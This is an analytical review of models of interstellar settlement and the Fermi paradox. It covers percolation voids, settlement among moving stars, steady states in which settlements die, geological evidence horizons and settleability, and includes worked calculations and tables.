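Hair and Hedman (2012), in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, added time steps to the percolation model. They used a three-dimensional grid on which a settlement could have up to 26 neighbors, and gave every settlement a new chance to expand at each step. According to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), a step lasted 1,000 years and ships traveled at 1 percent of light speed. After 250 steps, the civilization most inclined to expand had spread about 500 light-years, fast enough to fill the galaxy in less than 50 million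 years. Most large voids eventually filled, and the largest they found was about 30 light-years across. Hair and Hedman thought neighbors so close would have discovered us by now and concluded that their model did not support Landis's explanation.

The result follows largely from giving settlements repeated chances to settle their neighbors. If a settlement has a 1 percent chance per step of settling a particular neighbor, that neighbor has an 8 percent chance of still being empty after 250 steps. With six such settlements around it, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. Like Wiley, Hair and Hedman therefore showed how much the voids depend on refusals being permanent, not that permanent refusals fail to create voids.

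Allowing for time also makes it easier to connect civilizations by signals. *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) compares civilizations that all exist at once with civilizations that arise at different times. In the second case, a signal can outlive its sender and reach a civilization that did not exist when it was sent. When signals can be detected only over distances much shorter than light travels in a civilization's lifetime, the threshold for a network of listeners falls from about 4.5 civilizations within range to 1.3.

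### Do settlements take after their founders?

Landis decided at random whether each settlement would colonize, regardless of its founders. But only colonizing societies establish settlements, so every settlement descends from an unbroken line of them. If settlements inherit even part of their founders' inclination to colonize, P will be higher at the frontier than the average over all societies. Wiley likewise argued that natural selection would favor civilizations that expand.

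P could also fall from one generation to the next. Reactor points out that each group of settlers carries only part of its parent world's genetic diversity. If 90 percent survives each founding, only about a third remains after ten foundings, which might leave the newest settlements too vulnerable to disease to continue. Settlers could avoid this by bringing stored genetic material, so genetic loss seems a weaker influence on P than inherited enthusiasm.

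P may also differ between civilizations. If nine in ten of a civilization's settlements founded others, it would leave only about one system in a million empty. To explain Fact A in a galaxy with many civilizations, Landis must still assume that nearly all of them have a P below the threshold or not far above it. This is easier to believe than that nobody ever sends a ship, because each civilization may contain both societies that found settlements and societies that don't.

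The model applies less well to Tipler's self-replicating probes, which would not lose interest in expanding as a settlement might. Landis granted that, on Tipler's argument, they would also have no maximum range. He replied that a civilization that wanted as much information as possible within a fixed time would let its probes copy themselves for only a few generations, then have them build simpler probes that could not reproduce. But a civilization in no hurry would not have this reason to limit the copying. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects probes to explore the galaxy systematically, heading for stars rich in the heavy elements they need.

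Landis also ignored the motion of the stars, although he noted that their positions change over about a million years. Because of this motion, a society that chose not to colonize would not remain next to the same void, even if it never changed its decision.

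## Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues: settlement among moving stars

Newman and Sagan treated the stars as fixed, as did Landis and almost everyone who followed them. Real stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometers per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so a typical star moves 10 light-years relative to its neighbors every 100,000 years. Wright and colleagues accept fixed stars as a reasonable approximation for fast ships and short times. The approximation fails for slow ships and long waits, which are the cases where fixed-star models produce stalled fronts and lasting voids. When stars move, a settlement that has filled every system within range can expand again once new ones drift by.

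David Brin, Stephen Ashworth and Wright's group had each raised this objection before Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues built a model around it. Carroll-Nellenback's team also tried to avoid assumptions about motives. In their model, every settlement with a ship ready sends it to the empty system it can reach soonest.

### Ships and stars

The model's five inputs are the range of the ships, their speed, the launch interval (the time a settlement needs to prepare each ship), the typical speed of the stars, and the density of systems where a settlement could take hold. This last input equals the density of all star systems, ρ, times the settleable fraction f.

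Earlier models often assumed that settlers could adapt any planet to their needs. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues allow that many habitable worlds may be impossible to settle, which would make f small. They call this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), in which a world that counts as habitable proves impossible to settle. Native life might also rule a world out, for practical or ethical reasons.

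If r is the range of the ships, the most important quantity in the model is

η = fρr³.

This is roughly the number of settleable systems within range. Strictly, it is the number in a cube with sides of length r. A sphere of radius r holds about four times as many.

When η is above about 0.88, the average distance to the fourth-nearest settleable system is less than the range of the ships. Almost every system is then connected to every other by a chain of hops, and the ships set the pace. At lower densities, many settlements have no target and must wait for one to drift into range. The average wait is

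encounter time = 1 / (πr²fρv),

where v is the typical speed of the stars. If η is below 1/π, or about 0.32, a settlement's own star travels farther during this wait than a ship can fly. Launching ships then hardly speeds up the front, and the fastest stars carry it forward.

Suppose ships have a range of 10 light-years, travel at a hundredth of light speed and leave every 100 years. There are about 0.0023 star systems per cubic light-year near the Sun, so η is 2.3 if all of them are settleable. The chance that a frontier settlement has an empty system within range ahead of it is 1 − e^(−πη/3), or 91 percent. These settlements wait 100 years and the other 9 percent wait about 14,000, so the effective launch time, which is the average wait, is about 1,340 years. A typical hop of 7.5 light-years takes 750 years, so the front moves at about 750/(750 + 1,340), or 36 percent, of ship speed and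 crosses the galaxy in 28 million years.

If only a tenth of systems are settleable, η falls to 0.23 and the encounter time rises to 138,000 years. Among thousands of stars, the fastest moves about three times as fast as the average, or roughly 100 kilometers per second. At that speed the front crosses the galaxy in about 300 million years.

| Settleable fraction f | η | Effective launch time | Crossing time |
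|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1,340 years | 28 million years |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 8,400 years | 120 million years |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 22,000 years | about 300 million years |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 109,000 years | about 300 million years |

In this model, the settlement front crosses the galaxy in at most 300 million years, however poor the ships. With the 130,000-year pauses implied by Newman and Sagan's slow population growth, the crossing would take 1.3 billion years among fixed stars, but still no more than 300 million among moving ones.

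That limit is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that the fastest stars cross the galaxy in a straight line. Gravity bends their paths into orbits around the center. Settlers can therefore cross the disk only by moving from star to star or with the help of the galaxy's rotation, which the model leaves out.

### Filling in behind the front

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested their formulas by simulating 10,000 settleable systems in a long box with the volume of a cube between 100 and 464 light-years on a side. A star leaving through one side of the box reappeared on the opposite side. At the start, only the systems on one side were settled. The measured front speeds agreed well with the formulas over a hundredfold range of η and of ship speed. Part of this agreement comes from fitting, because they chose one number in the formula, the share of nearby systems that can help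 the front advance, to match the simulations.

Most gaps behind the front fill quickly. The settled fraction X, the share of settleable systems that are settled, rises along an S-shaped curve whose timescale depends on the effective launch time. Even with f at 0.1, X goes from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 1.4 million years.

Counting doublings gives a minimum time to fill the galaxy. One settlement becomes 100 billion after about 36 doublings. For those doublings to take 10 billion years, each would have to take about 270 million years. With a 10-light-year range, encounters are that rare only if fewer than about 1 in 20,000 systems is settleable. Filling the galaxy would take longer than the minimum because settlements cannot keep doubling where their neighbors are already full, and they also have to cover the distance. If a tenth of systems are settleable (f = 0.1), 36 doublings would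 take only 4 million years, so the 300-million-year crossing determines the fill-in time.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call their settlement times "lower limits", but the reasons they give imply that the times are upper limits. Their first reason is that they left out two sources of mixing: halo stars, which pass through the disk at high speed, and the shear that arises because stars closer to the center complete an orbit sooner. Their second is that they gave every settlement the same ships and never let the ships improve, although the settlements with the best ships would lead the expansion. All of this would make real settlement faster, as Wright says in Nautilus.

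### A rotating galaxy

Two simulations of whole galaxies give some idea of how rotation affects settlement. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, studied what a partly settled galaxy would look like from outside. They started an expansion about as far from the center as the Sun is. Ships traveled at a thousandth of light speed, and each new settlement immediately sent out large numbers of them. After 20 million years, settlers had taken about 15 percent of the stars. The front then reached the crowded center, and the share rose to 50 percent within another 5 million years.

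At that point the simulation stopped further settlement. Within 250 million years, rotation had drawn the settled part of the disk out into a spiral, which Zackrisson and colleagues expected to eventually blend into the rest of the disk. The central bulge would stay mostly settled for billions of years, because its stars mix only slowly with those of the disk. The mixing within the disk counts against large permanent voids there, even if every settlement stops expanding. But each particle in the simulation represented about a million stars, so it was too coarse to show voids a few dozen light-years across.

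In *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (2021), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues added rotation to their 2019 model and simulated ships that were even slower and launched less often. According to Centauri Dreams, the ships traveled at about 10 kilometers per second, had a range of 10 light-years and left each settlement at most once every 100,000 years. Their range was about equal to the average distance between stars where the expansion began. The part of the front moving inward sped up as it reached more closely packed stars, while the part moving outward stalled. At one point, ships settled a halo star that carried the settlement far across the disk, where it started a second front.

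The stall shows that a box with a uniform density of stars can also make settlement look too easy. Tsumura uses a disk in which the density falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 8,500 light-years from the center. If a tenth of systems are settleable and ships have a range of 10 light-years, η would not reach 0.88 until about 11,000 light-years closer to the center than the Sun is. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that civilizations that need vast amounts of energy could gather at the center instead of spreading across the galaxy, because of its closely packed stars and giant black hole.

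### When settlements die

So far, every settlement has lasted forever. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues next asked what happens if settlements die and leave their systems open to newcomers. Let T be the effective launch time and L the average lifetime of a settlement. Each settlement tries to found another once every T years on average, but succeeds only if the target is empty, which has probability 1 − X. The settled fraction therefore changes at the rate

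dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T − X/L.

The first term is new settlements and the second is deaths. In a steady state they balance, which gives

X = 1 − T/L.

If settlements last for less time (L) than they need to found another (T), the civilization goes extinct. If L is much longer than T, almost every system is settled. In between, the galaxy stays partly empty indefinitely, because systems keep emptying and filling again.

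Take the same ships as before, and suppose that 3 percent of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years. The encounter time is about 460,000 years. A quarter of settlements have a neighbor within range and can launch almost at once, so T is about 345,000 years and X is 0.65. An empty system receives settlers at a rate of X/T, or about once every 530,000 years. The chance that it has been empty for at least the past million years is

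e^(−1,000,000 × X/T) ≈ 0.15.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the chance at about 10 percent and call this "not terribly unlikely". The table shows how the chance changes with settlement lifetime.

| Settlement lifetime | Settled fraction X | Chance that an empty system has been empty for 1 million years | For 4 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years | 0 (extinct) | certain | certain |
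| 400,000 years | 0.14 | 67% | 21% |
| 500,000 years | 0.31 | 41% | 3% |
| 1 million years | 0.65 | 15% | 0.05% |
| 10 million years | 0.97 | 6% | 0.001% |

These figures assume that the system is empty now, but Fact A includes the observation that Earth is empty now. The probability that a settleable system is empty now is 1 − X, which equals T/L, or 35 percent with million-year lifetimes. The chance that a given settleable system is empty today and has been for a million years is therefore only about 5 percent.

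The intermediate range is narrow. For at least a tenth of settleable systems to be empty at any moment, settlements must last between 1 and 10 times the effective launch time. Nothing in the model makes their lifetimes fall in that range. This explanation improves on Landis's in one respect, since no society has to permanently refuse to expand, but it requires a coincidence between two unrelated numbers.

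The model also counts a settlement as dead if it permanently loses interest in sending ships, and then treats its system as open to others. That makes sense after an extinction, but a society that had only stopped sending ships would still occupy its system, so there would be fewer empty systems than the formula predicts.

### Clusters that outlive the average

The steady-state formula assumes that settlements and empty systems are evenly mixed. To test it, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran 117 simulations with different settlement lifetimes and settleable fractions, again with 10,000 systems each. Once they corrected the formula for ships still in flight, it mostly agreed with the results, but some simulated civilizations survived where it predicted extinction.

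In one run, η was 0.1 and settlements lasted 125,000 years, while the effective launch time was about 210,000 years, so on average settlements died before they could replace themselves. They survived where settleable systems lay close together. A new settlement there usually had neighboring systems within range, some of them recently vacated, so the group could keep replacing settlements that died. Settlements spread to passing stars, which sometimes started new clusters elsewhere. The space between clusters stayed mostly unsettled.

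In a run where a few clusters of tens of systems persisted, a system had about an 89 percent chance of having gone a million years without settlers. This is the model's most favorable case for an empty Earth in an inhabited galaxy. Like the intermediate cases in the formula, it needs particular conditions, because the clusters die out if settleable systems are too sparse and merge if the systems are dense enough.

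Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues go further and suggest that Earth, if in such a void, might never have been settled at all. Their own figure makes this unlikely. If a system has an independent 11 percent chance of being settled in each million years, it is settled about once every 8.6 million years on average, or roughly 500 times over Earth's 4.5 billion years. Because stars keep moving into and out of the voids, the voids last a long time compared with human history but not compared with the age of a planet.

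It is also unclear how long the clusters last, because each run covered only 20 encounter times, or about 6 million years when η is 0.1. The 2021 simulation with rotation does not resolve this, because its settlements lasted 100 million years, a thousand times the minimum launch interval, which was long enough to replace themselves easily.

### How long would the evidence last?

If Earth is settleable and the galaxy is in a steady state, settlers have probably been here before. The explanation for Fact A then depends on the evidence horizon, which is how long traces of a settlement would remain recognizable. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues set it at one million years based on the length of their simulations, not on geology.

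In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether we could detect an industrial civilization that lived on Earth long before humans. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Cities cover less than 1 percent of the planet today, and only a tiny fraction of living things become fossils. They concluded that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossilized bodies from a civilization that existed more than about 4 million years ago.

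With a horizon of 4 million years instead of one, the chance in the example with million-year settlements falls from 15 percent to 0.05 percent. Rarer settleable worlds and longer-lived settlements can raise that chance. If f is 0.003 and settlements last 10 million years, an empty system has about a 60 percent chance of having been empty for 4 million years. In the cluster case, an 89 percent chance for each million years becomes 63 percent over 4 million years.

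But the horizon should depend on how long the settlers stayed. Schmidt and Frank considered a civilization like ours, whose industry has lasted about 300 years and would appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimeters thick. In the example with f at 0.03, settlers would have occupied Earth for about two-thirds of its history, in stays averaging a million years. At Schmidt and Frank's rate of a few centimeters of ocean sediment per thousand years, an average stay would span tens of meters of sediment. The surviving ocean floor goes back about 170 million years, long enough for more than a hundred such stays.

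Settlers might still have left little trace. Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilization has to become more sustainable to last, which reduces its effect on the planet. But geologists seem much less likely to have missed a hundred occupations of a million years each than a single brief one.

### Is Earth settleable?

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues suggest that Earth's own life might make it unsuitable for settlers, or that settlers might choose to leave an inhabited planet alone. Either could explain why Earth is unsettled even if it is not in a void. Unsuitability would be a physical obstacle and could apply to many species, but the explanation based on choice comes close to the monocultural fallacy.

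Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022), in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, propose that settlers avoid stars like the Sun because they burn out too soon. The Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years, compared with 17 to 70 billion for the smaller, cooler K dwarfs, which make up 13 percent of stars. Civilizations that waited for stars to pass close by could settle every K dwarf within 2 billion years, using ships with a range of only 1.7 light-years.

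Haqq-Misra and Fauchez also calculate that settlers could reach every M dwarf, the smallest and most common kind of star, within 2 million years. This is impossible, because the calculation includes how often settlements multiply but not how far settlers have to travel. It allows 62 rounds of settlement with hops of up to 9.2 light-years, which would cover at most 570 light-years. The stars' own motion would add only a few hundred more, which is far too little to cross the galaxy.

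The slower version is possible, but a billion-year lifespan is long enough for settlers who expect to stay a million years, and the Sun has several billion left. Some settlers would probably choose the Sun if it were the nearest empty star.

The Aurora effect is also weaker for settlers who don't need a planet. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez cite Jones's suggestion that settlers could live in artificial habitats orbiting the new star, and Kipping expects the effect to matter less for self-replicating machines. Either would bring f closer to 1. With the ships in the example and settlements that last a million years, only about 1 system in 1,000 would then be unsettled at any moment, and most of those would already have a ship on the way.
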